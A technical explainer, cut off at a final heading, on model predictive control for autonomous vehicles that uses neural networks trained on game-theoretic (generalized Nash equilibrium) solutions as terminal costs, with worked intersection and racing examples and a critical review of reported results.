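# Model predictive control with learned game-theoretic predictions for multi-agent motion planning, and its safety guarantees

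## Predictive control and games between moving agents

Two self-driving cars reach an intersection without traffic lights. Car 1 is heading straight from south to north. Car 2 comes from the east and turns left, so their paths cross. Each car's controller has to choose an acceleration several times a second, and the best choice for either car depends on what the other does. Multi-agent motion planning is the general form of this problem, for any vehicle or robot that moves among others.

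One approach models the encounter between cars as a mathematical game. Engineers solve many such games in advance, train a neural network on the solutions, and put the network inside a controller that plans in real time. Proving that such a controller never hits anything is harder, and whether a proof is possible depends heavily on what it assumes about the other cars.

### Model predictive control

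Model predictive control (MPC) means optimising a plan over a short future window, applying only its first step, and then planning again. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s. To set it up for the intersection, take car 1 as the ego agent, the vehicle whose controller the engineer is designing. Its state is whatever the plan has to keep track of, here the position $s$ along the route and the speed $v$. Its input is what the controller can choose, here the acceleration $a$. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and input into the next state, after a time step of length $\Delta$:

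$$s_{k+1}=s_k+v_k\Delta+\tfrac12 a_k\Delta^2,\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+a_k\Delta .$$

A cost function scores each candidate plan, for instance by penalising harsh braking and departures from the desired speed. Constraints rule out any plan that breaks the speed limit, exceeds the limits of the engine or brakes, or comes closer to car 2 than a minimum distance $d_{\min}$. The horizon $N$ is the number of steps that the plan covers. *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) simulates this crossing with ten steps of 0.1 seconds, so each plan covers one second.

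Write $x_k$ for the ego agent's state $k$ steps from now, $u_k$ for its input, and $\hat y_k$ for the forecast, meaning the predicted positions of the other agents. At each time $t$ the controller solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V(x_N,\hat y_N)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=x(t),\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\\
& x_k\in\mathcal X,\qquad u_k\in\mathcal U,\\
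& \operatorname{dist}(x_k,\hat y_k)\ge d_{\min},\\
& x_N\in\mathcal X_f .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of a single step and $f$ is the dynamics. The sets $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the allowed states and inputs. The terminal cost $V$ scores the last state of the plan and stands in for the costs after the horizon. The plan must end in the terminal set $\mathcal X_f$, which is chosen so that a known control law can keep the car safely inside it forever. A typical choice is the set of states where the car is stopped before the crossing, which is safe provided that nobody drives into a stopped car. Many controllers, including the one by Kim and colleagues, omit the terminal set. Once the solver returns a plan, the car applies $u_0$, measures its new state and solves the problem again with the horizon shifted by one step.

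A safety claim for such a controller usually involves two properties. Constraint satisfaction means the car's actual motion, not only its plan, obeys every constraint at every time step. Recursive feasibility means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

A controller can easily lack the second property. Suppose car 1 is travelling at 5 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs $5^2/(2\cdot 2)=6.25$ metres to stop, but a one-second plan at constant speed covers only 5 metres. If a stationary obstacle lies 6 metres ahead, the plan ends short of it and satisfies every constraint, yet braking can no longer prevent the collision. A well-chosen terminal set rules out such plans, as a later proof shows.

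### Planning against a forecast

In *From Cooperation to Competition*, Zhu (2024) formulates the general problem with a forecast $\hat y$ that depends on the ego agent's plan, because other drivers react to what they see. Predict-then-plan drops this dependence. A prediction module produces a forecast, and the planner treats it as fixed whatever the ego agent does. The planner then solves an ordinary optimisation problem over the ego agent's own inputs, and it can use any prediction module. This simplification loses nothing when the other car is distant or ignores the ego agent.

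Problems arise when the agents react to the robot. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) describes two typical failures among pedestrians. In the "reciprocal dance", a robot surprises a person, the person reacts in a way the robot did not predict, and the two sidestep back and forth. In the "freezing robot problem", the predicted regions in which people might be grow until they cover every path, and standing still is the only plan that looks safe. Better forecasts reduce this uncertainty but do not fully solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work showing that a robot given everyone's exact trajectory could still freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a planner that does not account for this will choose an extreme detour or find no path.

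Between cars, the equivalent failure is gridlock, a standstill in which each agent waits for the others and none can proceed. Kim and colleagues deliberately produced it in a baseline for their own method by giving both cars a predict-then-plan controller whose terminal cost rewarded progress along the road. In the crossing described above, both cars pulled away from rest and drove into the intersection together. By six seconds, their momentum had left neither planner a feasible way to avoid a collision. A backup controller braked as hard as it could, and the cars stopped with each blocking the other.

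Kim and colleagues repeated the test for eight combinations of routes, with 100 starting positions for each. The share of runs that ended in gridlock ranged from zero, where one car turned left and the other right into the same exit road, to 100%, where two cars facing each other both turned left. Poor sensing cannot explain the gridlock, because the cars exchanged their planned trajectories without delay. The one-second horizon partly explains it. Kim and colleagues accept that a longer horizon could help but would require more computation, and they report that the naive scheme can still end in gridlock with a longer horizon.

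A Chinese news report, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), describes a similar standoff filmed in Austin, Texas, where robotaxis from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla blocked one another on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward and the Tesla tried reversing to make room, but repeated maneuvers did not clear the jam. The cars had no way to negotiate with another company's vehicles over who should go first. The video doesn't show what each car's planner predicted, so it can't establish what caused the gridlock.

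### Go or yield

A very small game can reproduce both the dance and the standstill at the intersection. Each car makes one choice, to go or yield, and its cost is its delay in seconds, with a collision counted as 100. Each cell of the table lists car 1's cost first. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | 100, 100 | 0, 4 |
| Car 1 yields | 4, 0 | 10, 10 |

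A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In the cell where car 1 goes and car 2 yields, car 1 would raise its cost from 0 to 10 by switching to yielding, and car 2 would raise its cost from 4 to 100 by switching to going. This cell is therefore an equilibrium, and by symmetry so is the cell where car 2 goes first. The other two cells are not equilibria, because when both cars go, either could lower its cost by 96 by yielding, and when both yield, either could lower its cost by 10 by going. So the game has two equilibria in definite choices, one for each passing order.

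Suppose both cars predict and then plan, and each controller forecasts that the other car will keep moving. Yielding then has a predicted penalty of 4, against 100 for going, so both cars stop and each incurs a penalty of 10. A moment later, each controller observes a stationary car and forecasts that it will stay put. The best reply is now to go, so both cars start, each controller observes a moving car, and both brake again. Each reply is optimal for its forecast, but every forecast is wrong because the other controller is predicting and replying in the same way.

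Computing an equilibrium removes this inconsistency, but the game has more than one, and the two controllers may choose different ones. If car 1's controller chooses "car 1 first" and car 2's chooses "car 2 first", both go and they collide. If each chooses the equilibrium in which the other car goes first, both wait. Randomising does not help much either. In the third equilibrium, which uses mixed strategies, each car goes with a probability $p$ that makes the other indifferent between going and waiting: $100p=4p+10(1-p)$, so $p\approx0.094$. Both cars then wait in about 82% of encounters and collide in nearly 1%. The expected cost to each is about 9.4, more than double the cost of yielding to a car that goes.

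Racing provides an example of the same structure with less artificial numbers. In *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) give each of two miniature cars three candidate trajectories and score each trajectory by its progress in metres. One trajectory per car leaves the track and earns −10, so the game reduces to two choices for each car. If both cars take the middle line they collide, and in the version where both are responsible for avoiding collisions, each earns −1. If only the leading car takes it, the leader earns 0.88 and the follower 0.81. If only the follower takes it, the leader earns 0.83 and the follower 0.86. Both of these outcomes are Nash equilibria. One way to choose between them is to let the leader commit first and the follower respond, which gives a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the leader takes the middle line. At an intersection,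 though, it may be unclear which car is the leader.

### Dynamic games and generalized Nash equilibria

Real cars choose whole trajectories. A dynamic game is a model in which several agents steer a shared system over time, each minimising its own cost. Collect the states of all $M$ agents in a joint state $z_k$, and write $\mathbf u^i$ for agent $i$'s whole sequence of inputs and $\mathbf u^{-i}$ for everyone else's. Then

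$$z_{k+1}=F(z_k,u^1_k,\dots,u^M_k),\qquad
J^i(\mathbf u^i,\mathbf u^{-i};z_0)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\ell^i(z_k,u^i_k)+\ell^i_T(z_T),$$

where $T$ is the length of the game. The choice of $J^i$ settles what kind of encounter this is. Zhu's example is a bottleneck one car wide, which a slower car in front and a faster car behind both want to enter. If the agents minimise a shared cost that rewards their total progress, the slower car should drop back and let the faster one keep its speed. If each car instead rewards its lead over the other, the slower car should speed up and cut in. The road and the cars are the same, but the preferred passing order is reversed.

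Collision avoidance adds a complication, because one car's choices restrict what the other is allowed to do. Let $\mathcal F^i(\mathbf u^{-i})$ be the set of input sequences that satisfy agent $i$'s constraints, given what the others do. A generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) is a set of sequences $\mathbf u^{1,*},\dots,\mathbf u^{M,*}$ such that, for every agent $i$,

$$\mathbf u^{i,*}\in\arg\min_{\mathbf u^i\in\mathcal F^i(\mathbf u^{-i,*})}J^i(\mathbf u^i,\mathbf u^{-i,*};z_0).$$

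Each agent's plan is then a best reply to the other agents' plans, and the same calculation produces both the forecast and the plan. The go-or-yield table becomes a game of this kind if a hard constraint against collisions replaces the value of 100 for a collision. If car 2 goes, car 1's feasible set then contains only yielding, and the game still has the same two equilibria.

Games with shared constraints tend to have many equilibria. *CorleoneGame* (2026), which describes a software library for dynamic games in biology, notes that these equilibria are typically not isolated points. For example, two cars pass each other on a road with one metre to spare. Car $i$ takes $w_i$ metres of it and minimizes $(1-w_i)^2$, subject to $w_1+w_2\le1$. If car 2 takes 0.3, car 1's best reply is 0.7, and car 2's best reply to 0.7 is 0.3. This split is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium, as is every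 other split that uses the whole metre.

A common refinement of the GNE, the variational equilibrium, requires all players to have the same Lagrange multiplier on the shared constraint. The multiplier is the rate at which a player's cost would fall if the constraint loosened. In this example it is $2(1-w_i)$, so equal multipliers force an equal split. The definition of a GNE does not require equal multipliers, and real drivers need not follow that rule.

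The definition also does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. According to *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026), there was still no general existence theory for equilibria in fixed input sequences in mid-2026, even for infinite-horizon games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and linear shared constraints.

### Fixed sequences and reactive rules

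The definition above uses open-loop strategies, in which agent $i$ observes the initial state $z_0$ and commits at the start to all its inputs $u^i_0,u^i_1,\dots$. A feedback strategy is a rule $u^i_k=\gamma^i_k(z_k)$ that maps the state the agents have reached at step $k$ to an input.

Open-loop and feedback equilibria differ in what would happen if a player deviated. In an open-loop equilibrium where car 1 goes first, car 1 compares its plan with alternatives while holding car 2's braking schedule fixed. In a feedback equilibrium, it holds car 2's rule fixed instead, and under that rule car 2 might stop braking and go as soon as car 1 hesitates. Only the feedback equilibrium represents how one driver influences another during the manoeuvre. *A system-level approach to generalized feedback Nash equilibrium seeking* (2025) sets aside open-loop equilibria because they are sensitive to noise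 and to errors in the players' decisions, whereas a feedback policy can detect such errors and adapt.

Feedback equilibria are harder to compute than open-loop equilibria. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes the open-loop problem as one optimisation problem per agent, and the feedback problem as a nested sequence of equilibrium problems, one for every time step. A popular compromise is to solve an open-loop game over a short horizon, apply the first inputs and solve again, as in MPC. The resulting behaviour reacts to the current state, but within each plan the agents still treat one another's input sequences as fixed, so it is not in general a feedback equilibrium. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (2026) chooses the horizon and terminal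 terms to bring this behaviour closer to the feedback equilibrium, and derives an upper bound on how far the trajectories deviate from it. The bound holds only for games without constraints, so it does not cover collision avoidance.

### Potential games

Some games collapse into a single optimisation problem. A game is a potential game if there is one function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as agent $i$'s cost whenever agent $i$ alone changes its plan:

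$$J^i(\mathbf u^i,\mathbf u^{-i})-J^i(\mathbf v^i,\mathbf u^{-i})=\Phi(\mathbf u^i,\mathbf u^{-i})-\Phi(\mathbf v^i,\mathbf u^{-i}).$$

If the agents share their coupling constraints, any joint plan that minimises $\Phi$ subject to the constraints is a GNE. Otherwise, some agent could lower its own cost by changing only its own plan without violating the constraints, which would also lower $\Phi$ and contradict the minimum.

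For the intersection, Kim and colleagues use a potential function that adds up both cars' driving costs and subtracts the distance the cars cover. This works because each car's cost depends only on its own motion and the cars interact only through the collision constraint. They point out that the approach does not extend to games with a zero-sum component, such as a race in which one car's lead is the other's deficit.

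A potential function makes equilibria easier to find but doesn't make them unique. In the go-or-yield table, the potential $\Phi$ is 96 when both cars go, 10 when both yield, and 0 for either passing order, so the two orders tie for the lowest value. In the full problem, the collision constraint separates the two orders in much the same way, since no collision-free path of small adjustments leads from "car 1 clearly first" to "car 2 clearly first" without both cars holding back at some stage. A numerical solver that improves a starting guess step by step will therefore tend to return whichever order was closer to the guess.

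### Why solve the game in advance

Computing a GNE at every control step would give the controller a consistent forecast and plan, but it is hard to do quickly enough. A controller that replans every 0.1 seconds must finish computing within that interval, and the game is much larger than the MPC problem. For the intersection, Kim and colleagues solve games of 200 steps, or 20 seconds, which is long enough for both cars to get through. If each car has two inputs, acceleration and steering, the game has 800 unknown inputs, compared with 20 for one car planning one second ahead. The collision constraint is also non-convex, so a solver can stall or fail to find any solution. Zhu, who developed DG-SQP, one of the stronger solvers for racing games, judges it too slow for real-time planning, partly because each iteration has to solve a constrained optimisation problem.

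To set up the game, the ego agent also needs the other agents' dynamics and costs, which it can seldom know. Faster computers would not remove this difficulty. Zhu illustrates the danger with two racing cars that each compute their own equilibrium and would collide if both followed their plans.

Solving the games offline deals with the time limit. Engineers draw thousands of starting states at random, solve the game from each without a time limit, and train a neural network to map a starting state to some feature of the solution. Running a small network takes far less time than solving a game. The network's predictions reflect the cost functions that the engineers assumed for the other agents and whichever passing order the solver found, and they also contain approximation errors. Designers differ over what the network should predict. Kim and colleagues train theirs to predict a single number,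 how well the encounter will turn out, and use it as the terminal cost $V$ in an otherwise ordinary MPC problem.

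## Learning the outcome of the game and using it as a terminal cost

Kim and colleagues call their controller Implicit Game-Theoretic MPC (IGT-MPC) because the game affects the plan only through the terminal cost. They tested it in simulation on a two-car race and the intersection described above. *Towards Scalable Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic and Complex Environments* (Kim, 2026) added a comparison with longer horizons, a run with simpler forecasts and a run with four cars.

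An engineer building such a controller makes choices at every step, from defining the game to adding the trained network to the MPC problem. These choices affect how the car drives, and most are hard to see in the finished controller.

### How a terminal cost replaces a longer horizon

A perfect terminal cost would make a long horizon unnecessary. Suppose other traffic responds to the ego agent by fixed rules, and $V$ gives the lowest expected future cost from each state. Planning one step ahead would then be optimal, because $V$ accounts for every later step. Nobody can compute this $V$ exactly for real traffic, so designers approximate it and plan a few steps ahead to correct part of the error.

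Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, tested a learned terminal cost on a simulated three-lane highway where the surrounding vehicles react to the truck. They trained a network by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator) to estimate the truck's future cost. With a one-step plan and no terminal cost, the truck collided in 86 of 100 episodes. With the network as terminal cost, it never collided. A two-step plan without a terminal cost also avoided every collision, so the network's benefit at longer horizons was better driving. A three-step plan with the network had an average cost of 329 per time step, against 754 for a five-step plan without it. Lengthening the plan did not always help when the network was used, since at five steps the cost rose to 1,872 and one episode ended in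 a collision.

Hamze and colleagues also tried a cruder terminal cost, which simulated a simple driving rule for 10 or 20 steps past the end of the plan. It was too optimistic because the truck kept a safe gap in the simulation, but the traffic then behaved differently. Simulating 20 steps led to more collisions than simulating 10 at every horizon they tested. IGT-MPC runs a similar risk because its labels are based on the other car following the equilibrium for up to 20 seconds.

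### Writing down the game

The game needs a length $T$, the dynamics of both cars, limits on their states and inputs, limits on how fast the inputs can change, a cost for each car and a collision constraint. For a race, *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach to the Solution of Open-Loop Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2024) gives car $i$, whose opponent is car $j$, the cost

$$J^i=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\Big(\|u^i_k\|^2_{P}+\|u^i_k-u^i_{k-1}\|^2_{D}\Big)+q_j\,s^j_T-q_i\,s^i_T .$$

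Here $\|a\|_P^2$ is the weighted square $a^\top P a$, and $s^i_T$ is car $i$'s progress along the track at the end of the game. The sum penalises large and abrupt inputs. The last two terms reward a car for advancing and for holding its opponent back, weighted by $q_i$ and $q_j$. For racing, Kim and colleagues use the same L-shaped track, with games of 25 steps, or 2.5 seconds. For the intersection, they use the potential function described above, with games of 200 steps.

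Every label in the dataset depends on these assumed costs. Kim and colleagues also give both cars at the intersection the same dynamics and limits, so their data contain no encounters between different vehicles, such as a small car and a loaded truck. *Learning monotone game-theoretic linear MPC* (2026) contrasts its method with IGT-MPC, which starts from a known game. The newer method estimates the agents' unknown costs from recordings of their behaviour, then solves the estimated game online. This is fast enough because the method is restricted to linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

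### Choosing the starting states

The engineer draws the starting states of both cars at random and keeps the rest of the game fixed. Kim and colleagues advise sampling states in which the cars can affect each other, since two race cars far apart have no interaction to learn from. They collected about 1,800 samples for the race. For the intersection, they sorted the possible pairs of routes into eight scenarios and collected about 2,000 samples for each.

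These samples cover the state space thinly. An intersection state has four continuous numbers, a position and a speed for each car, so 2,000 samples on an even grid would allow fewer than seven values for each number. The race network takes eight numbers, and 1,800 samples would allow between two and three values for each. A smooth function can be learned from so few points, but this function may not be smooth where the outcome changes from "car 1 first" to "car 2 first", which is the part that matters most.

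The training games also have to start from states like those at which the controller will use the network, which are the last states of candidate plans. Kim and colleagues start both cars from rest in every intersection test, but a few seconds later the cars are travelling at up to 5 metres per second. A network trained only on stationary cars would be unreliable at those speeds. The optimiser makes such errors worse because it picks the end state with the best predicted outcome, which tends to be one where the network overestimates how good the outcome will be. One remedy is to run the controller in simulation, record the end states of its plans, solve new games from those states and retrain the network.

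### Solving for an equilibrium

The intersection problem is a potential game, so Kim and colleagues find an equilibrium by solving one large optimisation problem over both cars' inputs with IPOPT, a general-purpose solver. For the race they use DG-SQP, which does not need a potential function. DG-SQP starts from a guess for each car's inputs, approximates the equilibrium conditions by a simpler quadratic problem, solves that problem, moves towards its solution, and repeats until the equilibrium conditions hold to within a small tolerance. The race cost above does have a potential function, although Kim and colleagues rule out the potential-game approach for races. It exists because a car's inputs cannot change its opponent's progress, and it equals the sum of both cars' input penalties minus each car's own weighted progress.

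Success rate matters more than speed for offline work. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach to the Solution of Open-Loop Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2022), which introduced the DG-SQP solver, reports that DG-SQP solved racing games more often than ALGAMES, a well-known alternative. ALGAMES is much faster. According to Kim, it can run more than 60 times a second inside a predictive controller, but the demonstrations involved at most three vehicles and simplified dynamics. For problems that simple, a designer may not need to train a network.

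DG-SQP finds only local equilibria. At a local equilibrium, no car can lower its cost by slightly changing its own plan, but a large change, such as passing on the other side, might still lower it. For the intersection data, IPOPT may likewise return a joint plan that is best only among similar plans, because the collision constraint is non-convex.

The initial guess therefore matters. In the 2024 racing study, the guesses came from a simple controller that held each car's speed and lane position, or from trajectories that followed the racing line and ignored collisions. The choice of solver can also bias the result. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) reports that many solvers tend to find the equilibrium with equal multipliers on the shared constraint, even when nothing in the problem requires it. The paper gives a method for computing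 other equilibria and choosing among them by a stated criterion. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) has the players agree on a selection criterion in advance, but the result still depends on which candidates the solver returns.

At an intersection, the engineer can solve each game twice, once from a guess in which car 1 goes first and once from a guess in which car 2 does, and keep the solution with the lower potential. This only doubles the computing time, and it makes the passing order in the data depend on the cost function and much less on an arbitrary guess.

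### Reducing a solution to one number

Each solved game contains two full trajectories, and IGT-MPC keeps one number per car. In the race, the outcome for car $i$ is its lead at the end of the game:

$$R^i=s^i_T-s^j_T .$$

At the intersection, both cars share one outcome, the total distance they have covered along their routes:

$$R^1=R^2=s^1_T+s^2_T .$$

A rough calculation shows why yielding early gives a higher total. Suppose each car has a top speed of 5 metres per second and accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A car that brakes from top speed to a standstill and then returns to top speed takes 5 seconds and covers 12.5 metres, while an undisturbed car would cover 25. If both cars stop, the total falls by 25 metres, plus whatever they lose while waiting. If one car slows early and arrives a second later, the total falls by only 5 metres.

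The outcome includes only the cars' positions at the end of the game, not the effort of getting there, so a solution with harsh braking and a gentle one get the same label if the cars end up in the same places. It is therefore not the future cost that the theory of terminal costs requires, and the engineer has to decide how many metres of progress are worth a given amount of braking. Hamze and colleagues avoid this problem by training their network on the same cost that their planner minimises.

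Predicting a single number has an advantage when a game has several equilibria with similar outcomes. Suppose that from nearly identical starts the solver sometimes lets car 1 go first and sometimes car 2. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the labels. At the intersection, the two orders give similar totals, so the average is close to both. In a race, the average can be badly wrong. If one equilibrium puts the ego car ahead by 2 metres and the other puts it behind by 2 metres, the network predicts a tie, which neither equilibrium produces.

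### Inputs and training

Each solution provides two training samples, one from each car's point of view. Write $q^i$ for the numbers that describe car $i$. The input to the network is

$$\varphi^i=\big(q^j,\;q^i-q^j\big),$$

the other car's state followed by the difference between the two. In the race, $q^i$ contains speed, heading error, progress and lateral error, which is the car's sideways offset from the path used to describe the track. It omits sideways speed and rate of turn, which the vehicle model does track, so the network cannot distinguish a sliding car from one with full grip.

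At the intersection, $q^i$ contains progress, speed and a signed code. The size of the code identifies the scenario, and its sign identifies the car's role. In the crossing described above, which is scenario 6, the car going straight has the code $+6$ and the car turning left has $-6$. The routes usually determine the signs. Two facing cars that both turn left are an exception, because rotating the intersection by 180 degrees swaps them, so Kim and colleagues' list of scenarios contains this pair in both orders. If the cars are also equally far from the crossing, only the sign tells them apart, and they must agree beforehand which one is "plus". A simulation can assign the signs, but cars from different companies would need a common rule.

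Kim and colleagues kept the networks small because the planner must compute their derivatives many times in every control step. The race network has two layers of 48 units and the intersection networks have two layers of 128, with a separate network for each scenario. All of them use the smooth function $\tanh$ in each layer. For training, Kim and colleagues scale the inputs and labels to a common range, minimise the squared error between predicted and actual outcomes, and stop early to avoid overfitting.

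### When the solver fails

The solver sometimes finds no equilibrium from a starting state. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping these states and labelling them with a low outcome because, they argue, the cars could no longer avoid a collision. Without these states, the network would have no data in the most dangerous region and might predict a good outcome there.

But a solver can also fail for numerical reasons. The 2024 racing study ran DG-SQP from 100 random starts and found an equilibrium from 94 of them. Replacing the rule that lets the solver accept a temporarily worse step with a standard one reduced that number to 35. The games were the same, so at least 59 of the 65 failures were numerical. With the weaker solver, the labelling rule would have wrongly marked more than half of the starting states as disastrous.

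When good states are wrongly labelled as bad, the planner tends to avoid them. The collision constraint still applies, so the car will probably hesitate or take a strange detour. Labelling a bad state as good is more dangerous, because the planner then steers the car towards a state it may not be able to escape.

A simple test can identify many of the failures where an equilibrium exists but the solver didn't find it. If both cars can brake to a stop from the starting state without colliding and stay stopped, then a collision-free joint plan exists. In a potential game with bounded inputs and a continuous cost, this implies that an equilibrium also exists, so the engineer should try again from a different initial guess. The same test works for the race cost above if both cars also stay on the track.

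Too large a penalty for failure can also make it hard for the network to learn the differences between good plans. Suppose ordinary outcomes lie around 70 metres, and the engineer labels the 5% of starts that failed with $-1{,}000$. The standard deviation of the labels is then about 233 metres. Dividing the labels by it shrinks a real difference of 5 metres between two good plans to about 0.02, which has little effect on the training loss. Labelling failures slightly below the worst ordinary outcome avoids this.

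### The planning problem

The trained network $\hat R$ enters the controller as the terminal cost $V=-\hat R$. At each time $t$, each car solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big(\|x_k-r_k\|_Q^2+\|u_k\|_{P}^2+\|u_k-u_{k-1}\|_{D}^2\Big)-\hat R\big(\varphi(x_N,\hat y_N)\big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=x(t),\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\\
& x_k\in\mathcal X,\qquad u_k\in\mathcal U,\qquad u_k-u_{k-1}\in\Delta\mathcal U,\\
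& \operatorname{dist}(x_k,\hat y_k)\ge d_{\min},
\end{aligned}
$$

where $r_k$ is a reference trajectory, either the racing line or the centre line of the road, and $\Delta\mathcal U$ limits how fast the inputs can change. The race adds a limit on tyre friction. The horizon is ten steps of 0.1 seconds in both problems. The last forecast $\hat y_N$ now has to include the other car's speed as well as its position, because the network needs both.

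The network scores the final state of each candidate plan as if a new game began there. The solver can adjust the ego car's final state $x_N$, but the prediction $\hat y_N$ is fixed. IGT-MPC is therefore still a predict-then-plan controller, and it uses the game only to evaluate where the one-second plan ends.

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues took the forecasts from what they call an oracle, which gives each controller the other car's planned trajectory. For the race, they added random noise to this trajectory. A real implementation also has to decide which car plans first, since two cars cannot both wait for the other's newest plan. They could take turns, or use the plans from the previous step.

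The problem has no terminal set, so it does not guarantee that a feasible plan will exist at the next step. When the intersection planner finds no feasible plan, the backup safety controller takes over and brakes.

### Results in the race

Kim and colleagues compared the learned terminal cost with a naive one that rewards the predicted lead at the end of the plan, $s^i_N-\hat s^j_N$. The planner cannot change the forecast $\hat s^j_N$, so the naive cost just rewards driving as far as possible in one second. One car followed a speed profile 10% slower than the other's but started in front. They ran each pairing from 100 starting states.

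| Faster car's terminal cost | Slower car's terminal cost | Races won by the faster car | Faster car's average lead (car lengths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 100% | 6.5 |
| Learned | Naive | 100% | 8.1 |
| Naive | Learned | 0% | −1.4 |
| Naive | Naive | about 50% | not reported |

The learned cost determined the winner in both mixed pairings. A slower car using it stayed ahead of a faster one in all 100 races. These pairings also show that the network helps against an opponent with a different controller, which the intersection study did not test.

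It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from anticipating the opponent. The naive cost values every position across the width of the track equally. The learned cost favours positions near the racing line, even though that line was not an input to the network. Some of the gain may therefore come from better cornering, which would also help a car driving alone. Comparison with a network trained on single-car solutions would separate the two effects, but none of the four pairings includes such a network.

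### Results at the intersection

The naive terminal cost at the intersection, which led to the gridlock described earlier, rewards the sum $s^i_N+\hat s^j_N$, so it again favors driving as far as possible. Both cars used the same terminal cost in each of the 100 runs per scenario, and a run counted as feasible if both planners found a plan at every step.

| Scenario | Feasible, naive | Feasible, learned | Gridlock, naive | Gridlock, learned | Average solve time, naive | Average solve time, learned |
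|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight; left turn into the same exit | 25% | 99% | 6% | 0% | 0.045 s | 0.061 s |
| 2. Two left turns from neighbouring roads | 1% | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0.055 s | 0.089 s |
| 3. Two straight routes that cross | 37% | 100% | 22% | 0% | 0.073 s | 0.10 s |
| 4. Left and right turns into the same exit | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.087 s | 0.091 s |
| 5. Straight; right turn into the same exit | 93% | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.075 s | 0.078 s |
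| 6. Straight; left turn from a side road | 0% | 99% | 43% | 0% | 0.082 s | 0.10 s |
| 7. Two left turns from facing roads | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0.077 s | 0.098 s |
| 8. Left turn across an oncoming car | 1% | 98% | 57% | 0% | 0.083 s | 0.084 s |

Over all 800 runs, the planners with the learned cost lost feasibility in 9, and those with the naive cost lost it in 548. Gridlock fell from 309 runs with the naive cost to none with the learned cost. A later section gives confidence intervals for counts like these.

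The cars' speeds in one run of scenario 1 show how the learned cost works. A car from the north drives straight on while a car from the east turns left into the same road. With the naive cost, both were approaching at 3.5 metres per second after 4 seconds, and the safety controller had to intervene 2 seconds later. With the learned cost, the car going straight had slowed to 2.3 metres per second at 4 seconds and the other had reached 4.6, so the passing order was already settled.

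In scenario 6, where two cars cross an intersection, the learned cost changed during the encounter. At 4 seconds it favoured a final speed of 2 to 3 metres per second for car 1 and 4 to 5 for car 2. By 6 seconds car 2 was in the middle of the intersection, and the cost for car 1 had begun to favour speeding up. Both cars had cleared the intersection by 12.5 seconds.

The table does not report collisions. Losing feasibility means that the planner found no plan and the car braked, which may or may not have been enough to avoid a collision. It does not always lead to gridlock either. In scenario 6, the naive planners lost feasibility in every run, but only 43% of the runs ended in gridlock.

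The naive cost is also a weak baseline, because it doesn't account for giving way and both cars use it at once. A controller with a simple traffic rule, such as letting the car nearer to the crossing go first, would be a stronger one, especially as the cars already exchange their plans. Because the other car always ran the same controller, the 800 runs measure how well IGT-MPC cooperates with a copy of itself, not how well it handles a human driver who ignores the passing order in the data.

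Computing time is a practical obstacle because the controller has 0.1 seconds for each step, and the average solve took 0.10 seconds in scenarios 3 and 6. Many individual solves therefore probably exceeded the limit, and a moving car, unlike a simulation, cannot wait for the solver. Kim and colleagues suggest that a faster solver would help. The network added a similar overhead to the truck controller of Hamze and colleagues, raising its time per step from 6.3 to 91.6 milliseconds with a three-step plan, though its limit was 200 milliseconds.

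### Longer horizons and the full game

If a one-second horizon causes the gridlock, a longer one might prevent it without modeling the game. Kim tested this in scenario 6 with the naive terminal cost. With horizons of up to 40 steps, the plans did not reach far enough into the intersection, and the cars still deadlocked. With 100 steps, or 10 seconds, both cars got through.

In this encounter, ordinary predict-then-plan control with exchanged plans could resolve the conflict with a long enough horizon. Kim objects that the larger problem takes much longer to solve, but gives no solve time. Kim also considers the resulting passing order worse for the cars' total progress, because car 1 went first, whereas car 2 went first in the game solution and under IGT-MPC. (One sentence in the dissertation reverses the order, but the rest of the account and the figures agree on car 2.) The dissertation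 does not give the size of the loss, and a solver that finds only local solutions cannot prove which order is best.

Kim also compared IGT-MPC with a direct solution of the whole game from the same start. Both cars' positions stayed close to the game solution, with small differences in speed. Solving the game took 14.4 seconds, or 144 control steps, by which time both cars would have left the intersection. At that rate, solving 2,000 games offline takes eight hours. That is a modest amount of computing time for a fixed intersection, but the total grows if every new road layout needs its own data, and Kim and colleagues accept that their networks do not carry over to other layouts.

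### Does the quality of the forecast matter?

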